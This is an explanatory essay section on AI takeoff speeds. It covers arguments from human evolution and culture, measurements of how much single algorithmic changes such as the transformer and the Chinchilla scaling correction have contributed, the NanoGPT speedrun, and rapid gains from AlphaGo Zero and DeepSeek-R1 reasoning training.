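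One reply is that communication alone would not have been enough, since chimpanzees that could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. A sceptic can accept this and still say that a species gains the ability to accumulate knowledge only once. Humans already have it, so on this view a further improvement in brains or algorithms need not produce another gain as large.

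Yudkowsky answers that humans may be only just over the threshold. People pass on skills slowly and badly, whereas an AI could copy a complete skill, or make thousands of copies of an Einstein, all able to read one another's thoughts. The sceptic can respond that the first 1% of the ability to share knowledge may be worth more than the other 99%. A discovery still spreads eventually through a hundred million people who share knowledge badly, and a thousand perfect communicators might not outperform them. Yudkowsky then points out that the printing press helped a great deal, which is hard to explain if speech and writing had already brought most of the benefit.

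One could argue similarly that humans can already think about anything thinkable, so no mind could be more general. He finds this much weaker than the argument about communication, because plenty of people try to learn linear algebra and fail. He accepts that human ancestors crossed some thresholds, but doubts that a species as young as ours has crossed all of them.

That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a small change could reach the next threshold. Language models already have some of the advantages Yudkowsky had in mind. They have been easy to copy from the start, and developers can run them on new hardware whenever they like. Both abilities have been very useful, but neither caused a sudden jump in general intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that one-time gains are hard to confirm or rule out from records of past growth.

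### The case for culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich goes further than Yudkowsky's sceptic. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that humans dominate the planet because each generation adds to what the last one learned, and that individuals are much less clever than they think. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people lived on, but skipped steps in its preparation that they did not know were necessary and did not work out for themselves. They grew weaker even though they ate plenty of it, and only one of the last party survived, with the help of the Yandruwandha.

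Experiments with apes and children partly support him. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. Critics have objected that the apes, unlike the children, had to learn from a different species.

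Lewis Dean and colleagues tested accumulation more directly in 2012, with a puzzle box that had three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. In five of eight groups of children aged three and four, at least two children reached the last stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees did, after 30 hours with the box. The children who did well had often copied others, received spoken instructions or been given rewards by another child.

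The difference may not be absolute. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees a machine that released peanuts if they fetched a ball, held a drawer open and put the ball inside. None worked it out in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, 14 others learned to do it. So chimpanzees can pick up a skill they failed to invent, which is one requirement of culture.

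Reasoning backwards from living people is also problematic because, as *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out, modern humans may be unusual in some way that had nothing to do with their rise. Chihuahuas differ from wolves in many ways, but nobody thinks their ancestors succeeded because they were unusually loyal. Similarly, children may imitate so well because their ancestors had already relied on culture for hundreds of thousands of years.

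If Henrich is right, step 4 of the original argument is mostly wrong, because the difference in achievements comes from what individuals learn from one another. But a modest change in brains could still have started this buildup of culture. Culture is so useful that even small beginnings should have led to more of it and to better brains, so it remains a puzzle why this happened only in humans (Stout and Hecht, 2017).

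### What natural selection favoured

Paul Christiano answers that natural selection was not favouring culture or technology. A chimpanzee that is slightly better at finding fruit or making allies leaves more offspring, but one that is slightly better at science does not. An individual who passes on knowledge may benefit little from doing so, even if the group benefits. Christiano would therefore not be surprised if simple changes made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. Once conditions changed so that such abilities helped individuals reproduce, the abilities could improve very quickly.

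He concludes that we can learn little about AI from human evolution. Progress is usually steady in whatever natural selection or people are optimising, and can be sudden in everything else. Developers are trying to make AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to rise smoothly.

AI Impacts predicts from this that selection for human-like success could have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like people but somewhat less capable. Some evidence supports this. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, and researchers found stone tools with its remains. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among people and used a keyboard of symbols, carried out 72% of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests in a study that Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues published in 1993, compared with 66% for a two-year-old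 girl. Kanzi never learned to speak or to string many symbols together, and one bonobo is not much evidence. But his ancestors can't have gained anything from understanding English, so apes can evidently do more than they were selected to do.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* rejects Christiano's conclusion. It argues that evolution moves in small steps, so if ability rose sharply, there must be places where a small step makes a big difference. A method that looks for improvement directly should find such places more often than evolution does. One reader replied that ability may have risen steadily once selection began to favour it, which is fast only compared with the long period when nothing favoured it.

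The most careful examination of Christiano's argument is by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. *Changing selection pressures argument* credits Ngo with naming the argument in 2020, two years after Christiano published it. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. He assigns a 45% probability to Christiano's explanation, that selection did not favour cultural skills directly, 40% to culture not being much use until a species is already clever or sociable enough, and 15% to cultural skills being too complex for animals without human-like minds.

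This last explanation is the most interesting for AI, because it would produce a jump even under steady selection. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. The skill then lasts for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − p) generations, counting the one in which it fails:

| Chance of copying correctly | Average length of the chain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 55% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
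| 99% | 100 |

An improvement of five percentage points barely lengthens the chain for a poor learner but doubles it for a good one. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore have a huge effect on culture if it came at the right moment. In practice the effect would be less abrupt, because some skills are much easier to copy than others and would start to accumulate earlier.

Ngo also doubts that people are as different from natural selection as Christiano assumes. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Ngo suspects that a biologist who had studied chimpanzees without ever seeing culture would not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

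Ngo gave a 50% chance that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems. If the two claims were independent and Christiano's argument needed both, it would have a 15% chance of being right. Ngo did not draw that conclusion. He called his estimates very rough and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast rise.

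The 50% figure also supports Christiano's opponents. If a simple change would have transformed chimpanzees, then simple changes to a mind can have enormous effects, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Christiano's defence is that developers would find and use such changes early, while the systems are still weak. This defence depends on the second question, on which Ngo thinks Christiano is probably wrong.

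### Engineers who select for ability

Unlike natural selection, AI developers know what intelligence is good for. They can also test a model on mathematics or programming without waiting generations for a useful ability to spread. An AI doesn't have to be good at everything to be worth building. Ngo observes that an animal must be able to do everything it needs to survive, whereas people can do whatever a machine does badly. These differences make it less likely that a valuable ability will go unrewarded for millions of years.

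But developers select for general intelligence only indirectly. They train models to predict text or to solve problems whose answers are easy to check, and hope that the skills carry over. Ngo thinks this could repeat evolution's pattern, with an important ability appearing as a by-product of training for something else. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point about the narrow tests that researchers rely on. The pattern would matter most for abilities that are hard to score, such as judging which research question is worth asking.

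Ngo adds that training produces most of a modern network's detailed design, while people contribute only the broad ideas. Researchers who don't understand those details may overlook a simple improvement for a long time. He also guesses that new ideas now tend to make better use of compute instead of replacing it, which would increase the effect of any hardware overhang.

The gain from culture is harder to repeat, because a language model learns from thousands of years of writing and so starts with most of what Henrich thinks sets humans apart. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that this kind of gain is no longer available. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture made that learning available to later generations, and Pope estimates that it was about a billion times what had been passed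 on before. He doubts that AI research has a similar untapped resource.

Training each new model largely from scratch seems to waste earlier training in the same way, but the loss is limited because, as Pope points out, every leading model uses far more compute than the last. If each one uses four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, or a third of the newest model's compute. Even if none of the earlier training were wasted, the gain would be equivalent to about 33% more compute.

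This covers only what models learn in training. Most of what a model works out while doing a job for one user never reaches its other copies, so in this respect it is still like an animal whose knowledge dies with it. Developers have an obvious reason to fix this and are trying to, whereas natural selection could not aim for culture in advance. They would probably use a method even if it worked badly at first, and the gain would arrive in stages. The ape comparison suggests that the gain might instead be sudden if what copies taught one another was too unreliable to build on, and a small improvement then moved them from the top of the table to the bottom.

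## How much single algorithmic changes have been worth in language models

Researchers can measure how much one idea contributes to a language model by removing it from the design, training the model again and measuring how much more compute it needs to perform as well as before. They can't rerun human evolution without one gene. These experiments, along with records of released models and of a public competition, provide quantitative evidence on a question that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 without such data.

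### Gains that depend on compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as a function of compute, f(C), rather than as the single number used so far. The old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C ÷ f(C). If f(10¹⁸) is 20, the new method needs 5 × 10¹⁶ operations to match the old one with 10¹⁸.

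As compute grows, a language model's loss tends to fall along a curve known as a power law. It approaches a floor, E, that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. For the two methods, the loss is:

old method: E + A × C^(−a)

new method: E + B × C^(−b)

A and B set the height of each curve, and the exponents a and b set how steeply it falls. Setting the old method's loss at C equal to the new method's loss at C ÷ f(C) gives:

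f(C) = (A ÷ B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's curve is steeper, the gain grows with scale as long as both power laws hold.

### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model training was becoming three times more efficient each year, and that it had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They inferred this from the published results of many models and did not measure what any particular idea contributed. Gundlach's team tried to find the ideas responsible.

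The team trained a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss:

| Modern component | Gain over the older alternative |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67 times |
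| Rotary encoding, a way to represent word order | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a different response curve for the units | 1.17 times |
| A simpler formula for rescaling signals | 1.09 times |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | less than 1.05 times |

Even these modest figures overstate what the changes achieve together. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the earlier LSTM design to the transformer, predicts a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. For four refinements made after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times. The researchers compare this to testing the value of a modern car's engine by replacing it with one from a Model T. The car would run worse than a real Model T because its other parts were designed for a different engine, so the test would make the modern engine look more valuable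 than it is.

The team used estimates from other research for changes it had not tested: a factor of 2 for a design called mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together with the changes it had tested, these gave a factor of about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) found that three popular improvements together gave a gain of 3.5 times on a model of about 165 million weights. Published estimates of the transformer's gain at large scale ranged from 10 to 50 times. He concluded that the most valuable advances show little benefit on small models. One of them, multi-query attention, reduces the memory a model needs. It attracted little interest in 2019, when researchers tested it mainly on models that had memory to spare.

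### The transformer and the Chinchilla correction

Before 2017 many leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes text one token at a time and compresses everything so far into a memory of fixed size. A transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available. For each position in the text, it computes a score for every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information stored for those tokens. This operation, called attention, fits on one line:

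softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the network computes from the text, d is the length of each row in Q and K, and softmax turns scores into weights. A working transformer has other parts, but its central idea is very short.

Gundlach's team trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes to see how the transformer's advantage changes with scale. The models ranged from 1.6 million weights up to 29 million for the transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4.

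The difference comes from the fitted exponents, which were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Since 1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093 is 0.28, the gain grows in proportion to C^0.28. By the fitted curve, an LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to get from the first loss to the second, so the gain should rise by a factor of 100^0.28, or 3.6, from 7.9 to about 28. This is close to the 29 reported. Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77. A transformer without the later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, so nearly all the extra steepness came from the original design.

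The second change corrected a mistake in how to divide a training budget between model size and text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that, with ten times the compute, developers make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly a factor of three each. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with about the same compute.

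Gundlach's team derived a formula for the saving, on the assumption that the 2022 result is exactly right and that developers had followed the 2020 advice to the letter. It gives these values:

| Compute spent by the old rule | Gain from the corrected rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 times |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 times |
| 10²² | 3.4 times |
| 10²⁴ | about 18 times |

The mistake made almost no difference at the scale of Kaplan's experiments, which helps explain why it went uncorrected for two years. Byrnes adds in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that finding it required a series of very expensive training runs. But developers may not have followed the 2020 formula closely. At GPT-3's compute, it calls for about 500 billion weights, but GPT-3 had 175 billion. So the real saving was probably smaller than the table suggests.

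A leading model in 2023 used about 1.3 × 10²² operations, according to the trend the team used. At that scale, the transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain, the corrected budget for a 3.7-fold gain and everything else for a 2.6-fold gain, which multiply to about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be measured in logarithms. The transformer alone accounts for 72% of the total, and the transformer and corrected budget together, a factor of about 1,300, account for 88% (log 1,300 ÷ log 3,360). At 10¹⁶ operations, the same eleven years of ideas produce only about a 20-fold gain.

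### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and most of the 3,360-fold gain comes from extrapolating far beyond the models the team trained. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic, since an earlier version of the study extended its curves by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. When Gundlach's team kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed and varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two largest changes accounted for most of the gain in every case.

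Better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and nobody has made the same effort for LSTMs.

The earlier version, which went up to about 10²³ operations, gave a total of more than 20,000, almost exactly the figure it was meant to explain. Byrnes found the match suspicious because the study omitted techniques for handling long texts, which should account for some of the progress. The revised total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and the researchers suggest that better data, errors in the exponents or many small innovations could explain the difference.

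One of the supposedly constant gains, from mixture-of-experts models, may also grow with compute. These models contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Gundlach's team credited this design with a twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies, which found gains of 7 times at 10²² operations and 20 times at 10²⁰. Their estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If they are right, progress came from three or four ideas instead of two, and even more of it depended on scale.

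### What separates the best released models

Experiments on small models can be checked against the models that companies have released. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's training compute, release date and developer to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They attributed whatever these three factors couldn't explain to the individual model.

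One study found that compute explained 80% to 90% of performance among the highest-scoring models. It estimated that methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. In the study's statistical model, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so a 7.5-fold gain doubles the odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 67%. The study reported that the compute used for the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the same period.

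The 5,000-fold increase in compute looks too high. It would mean that GPT-4.5 used about 200 times as much compute as GPT-4. The two models compared are Llama 2, which Meta trained with about 8 × 10²³ operations, and GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI has published no figure. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which is a common guess, the increase over Llama 2 was about 240-fold. That would reduce the share credited to compute, but compute would still have grown far more than shared methods improved.

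Company secrets mattered mainly for smaller models. The most efficient developer, Microsoft, got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek, despite its reputation for efficiency, got 2.3 times as much. Within a single company, after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. This does not show that companies have secret algorithms worth a 41-fold gain, because a developer can also tune a model for the kind of question on the test. On a mathematics test, where such tuning is easier, the gap was 186-fold. A small model can also learn from the answers of a larger one, whose compute the calculation leaves out.

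These results are evidence against the idea that one company's private discovery has already put it far ahead. They are weaker evidence about the value of algorithms in general, because nearly all the models were transformers. The statistical model therefore attributes to compute improvements that the transformer made possible. With the exponents from Gundlach's experiments, 5,000 times more compute removes 55% of a transformer's avoidable loss but only 43% of an LSTM's.

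### Data as the missing part

Some researchers think better training text explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025) makes the general argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with different combinations of the two. On ten fairly easy tests, using 10¹⁹ operations for training, the newest text brought a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest design brought a 3.7-fold gain.

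Patel and Han put the joint improvement at 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is less than the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give. As in Gundlach's experiments, the combined gain is smaller than the separately measured gains would suggest.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of it kept very large training runs from breaking down, which doesn't show up as a saving on a small model. They also expect carefully selecting text to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from worse material.

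Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, thinks the way developers use data has changed more than the data itself. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset perhaps ten or more times, and he suspects a larger dataset of the same quality would have produced much of the gain. He estimates the benefit of better quality alone at 2 to 4 times.

Companies spend billions of dollars on human experts, filtering and artificial text to improve their training data. No one short idea produced the 12-fold gain, so improvements in data fit Hanson's picture of many small contributions better than the transformer does.

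### The NanoGPT speedrun

The clearest record of small improvements comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a language model as quickly as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model with about 124 million weights on a fixed collection of text until its loss reaches 3.28. METR (2026), a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, examined every record between May 2024 and March 2026. In that time, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The average step was a gain of less than 5%, but together the steps made training 31 times faster.

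METR sorted the records by how original each idea was. Routine and moderately difficult changes, such as adopting a newly released software library, accounted for a factor of about 21. Deeper ideas accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One was Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights, which developers later used in large Chinese models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR points out that the records include only ideas that worked, so nobody knows how many failed.

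In October 2026 Herman Brunborg cut the competition's record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 with one change. Until then the competition had been a very good example of progress without big ideas. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the method, which looks up n-gram patterns and gives them to the network as hints. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and counting what usually follows each run is one of the oldest ways to predict text. The gain of about 6 times was larger than all the improvements since the start of 2025 combined. Most of those had saved less than 3% each, through changes such as halving one setting or upgrading a library.

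So an old and simple idea had gone unused while dozens of people competed to save fractions of a second. But it was worth only about two years of progress at the competition's earlier pace. It may be worth much less outside the competition, because a large model trained on trillions of tokens will have learned most short patterns without it. Gundlach found that the earlier speedrun improvements helped the smallest models slightly more than larger ones, and the competition's founder, Keller Jordan, has said some are unlikely to work at scale.

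The speedrun is also relevant to Byrnes's belief that people soon get close to the best an approach allows. He expects large savings from fitting software to particular chips, but says these have a ceiling. According to Gundlach, such savings account for a factor of only about 1.1 in the speedrun, and nearly all the rest came from needing fewer operations. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a record that stayed near three minutes for half a year, after many optimisations, and then started falling again. In 2024, when the transformer was seven years old, transformers of this size could still be improved at least 28-fold. Byrnes can fairly answer that small models are easy to tune for one narrow target, but the result is still evidence against the view that a new approach matures within months.

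### The dispute over yearly rates

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because people count different things:

| Source | Gain per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | about 1.3 times | Core learning algorithm since 2018, without the transformer |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | Public designs and text, small models |
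| Gundlach | 1.6 times | Speedrun and GPT-2 copies, with data and size fixed |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times | Algorithms since 2012, at the compute of leading models |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3 times | All methods shared between companies, 2023–2024 |
| Epoch AI | about 10 times | All training, including data and later training stages |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | Cheapest model to reach a given level, 2023–2025 |

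The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the least training compute that any model has needed so far to reach each level of ability. This measures how quickly others can catch up, and part of the reduction in compute comes from training models to imitate bigger ones. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's ability with about 3% of that model's training compute. A developer can't use this method to reach a level that no model has reached before.

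The method also gives strange results when it uses few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. That comparison alone would imply a fivefold gain in efficiency in a month, or a 244-million-fold gain if that rate continued for a year.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate of improvement was about fourfold a year. He wrote that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, that is a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who also counts the new chips in full has counted it twice.

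As a check on his account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, Karpathy's program for training a model that matches GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes divides this into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips and 8 from better data. He did not measure these factors, but chose them to show that his account was plausible.

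A tenfold gain equals nearly nine years of progress at the lowest rate in the table and less than seven months at the highest.

### How much of the transformer's gain came at once

The transformer had a weaker predecessor, as Christiano would expect. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a network that still processed text one word at a time. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google built a model around attention alone. Its smaller version used about a seventh of the training compute of Google's LSTM-based system and was better at translating English into German, so their first paper already showed a gain of at least 7 times.

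The extrapolated gain of 77 times for that year is less certain. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the gain was worth four years of progress. If they improve 1.6-fold a year, which may be closer to the pace without such breakthroughs, it was worth about nine years, just short of the ten that AI Impacts uses to mark a rare discontinuity.

The rest came as developers bought more compute. Gundlach's team calculates that a transformer whose design never changed would have seemed to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, only because each new model was larger. It would have shown no improvement relative to an earlier transformer design. A smooth upward trend can therefore come from a single old discovery whose value is still growing, so it doesn't prove that researchers are making new discoveries at a steady rate.

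Forethought argues that the transformer would have produced a much larger jump if nobody had invented it until 2026 than it did in 2017. Even a very poor version might have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and a good one 1,000 times. But such a long delay would have been unlikely, because the more compute researchers use, the easier it is to notice that a method like this works better.

A future method could repeat the pattern from a much higher starting point. Suppose it only matches the transformer's efficiency at 10¹⁸ operations, but its advantage grows with compute as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. It would be 3.6 times as efficient as the transformer at 10²⁰ operations, about 13 times at 10²² and about 170 times at 10²⁶. A company that tested it only on small models would see no reason to continue. If the company tested it at increasing sizes, it could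 predict most of the gain and go from the first promising test to a full-sized model as quickly as it could free the chips.

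## Fast gains from new training methods in Go and in reasoning models

Most of the gains in the last section came from methods that did the same work with less compute. New training methods that take only a few sentences to describe have also led quickly to abilities that no earlier system had. A Go program became the strongest player in the world by playing against itself, language models learned to solve competition mathematics by writing out their reasoning at length, and a network with 7 million weights outscored some of the largest language models on a set of puzzles.

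### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, four games to one. That version had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and started from random play.

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. Before moving, the program also searches ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far in the search. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, and the training method exploits this difference:

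1. The program plays against itself, using the search to choose every move.
2. For each position, it records how much of the search went to each move and who eventually won.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses move closer to the search results and its forecasts move closer to the real outcomes.
4. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

Apart from a small term that discourages large weights, the error that training reduces is:

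(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ, summed over all moves a

Here z is the outcome of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's forecast, πₐ is the share of the search that went to move a, and pₐ is the probability the network gave that move.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

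AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. Training it took far more hardware. Each search lasted about 0.4 seconds, so if a game has about 200 moves, one such machine would have needed more than twelve years to play the 4.9 million training games. Finishing them in three days would have taken roughly 1,500 machines. Its successor, AlphaZero, used 5,000 of Google's first-generation chips in training, according to a summary of *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go*. The method was simple, but few organisations could have afforded to try it at this scale.

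### How sudden the gain in Go was

Silver and colleagues rated the AlphaGo versions on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. Dividing each gain by the time between the programs' public appearances gives a rough rate of progress:

| Program | First public result | Elo rating | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | |
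| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 119 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 112 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | October 2017 | 5,185 | 36 |

The first AlphaGo was a much bigger break with the past than AlphaGo Zero, which was not a jump relative to DeepMind's own recent trend. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) shows the first AlphaGo about 1,200 Elo points above Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program, though the first AlphaGo also ran on 176 graphics chips.

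Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master helps to show how much AlphaGo Zero gained by giving up human knowledge. Master had the same network design, learning method and search, but it began by learning from human games and used some hand-designed features, and it was rated 327 points lower. Two changes to the network made a larger difference in a separate test on a fixed set of games. Adding connections that let signals skip layers, a technique from image recognition, added more than 600 points, and merging two networks into one added about another 600. These results suggest that the 100–0 victory had several causes, although Silver and Hassabis give most of the credit to the new algorithm.

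Self-play training in Go also had weaker predecessors, as Christiano would expect. Silver and colleagues mention two, NeuroGo and RLGO, that reached only a weak amateur level. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had already used repeated rounds of self-play to train one of its networks.

AlphaZero soon used essentially the same algorithm to learn chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), though it needed a separate training run for each game. But the method relies on rules that state exactly what each move does and who has won, and most work outside games has no such rules. Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would help with problems such as protein folding. DeepMind later achieved a breakthrough there with AlphaFold, but that program learned mainly from protein structures that biologists had already measured.

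### Yudkowsky's reading and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of his 2008 debate with Hanson. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he recalled that Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components to matter more than a system's basic design. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than its predecessors even though it used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries. One company had built it with a simple design, without needing components from an industry of suppliers.

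Yudkowsky was also struck by how fast Go programs improved. In about two years, they went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any program redesigning itself. He had thought of self-improvement as the main source of such rapid gains, and he admitted that he would have lost money betting against this one. He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that people still took centuries to learn to play it well.

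Hanson replied that one unusually large advance is weak evidence of how large advances usually are, just as one big earthquake should hardly change estimates of how often earthquakes happen. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence. He also saw AlphaGo Zero as another simple, general tool, like methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Each such tool does some tasks better than any human, but most useful software combines them in complicated ways. He did not think one more tool was much evidence that a few would be enough for general intelligence.

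Suppose, for illustration, that AI research produces an advance of this size every five years on average if progress is lumpy, and every twenty years if it is not. The chance of seeing exactly one in a decade is 27% if progress is lumpy and 30% if it is not, so a single advance is almost no evidence either way. Seeing three in a decade would be about fourteen times as likely if progress is lumpy. AI Impacts likewise thought that one case among many areas of AI should not raise expectations much. It would have given AlphaZero more weight if people had already been working hard to make one system play many games, but it had not investigated whether they had.

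Hanson's point about counting was sound, but later events have strengthened Yudkowsky's case. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented on Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple design with a lot of compute beat many specialised programs. Reasoning training may be another example, and it affects a much wider range of work than training for Go does.

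### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers reached through long written working. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method of its own. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a language model that had 671 billion weights and had learned only to predict text. They then trained it as follows:

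1. Give the model a question whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task with test cases.
2. Have the model write 16 separate solutions.
3. Reward each solution if its final answer is right, with a further reward for using the required format.
4. Adjust the weights to make solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the model can change at once.

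The size of the adjustment depends on this quantity:

(reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 solutions are correct and all use the right format, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success strongly affects training. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but during training its written reasoning grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

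The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, raised its score on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The new training ran on 512 chips for a little over eight days and cost about $202,000 at rental prices, excluding the cost of the original language model. DeepSeek had reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train that model, and the new training added less than 4% to that total.

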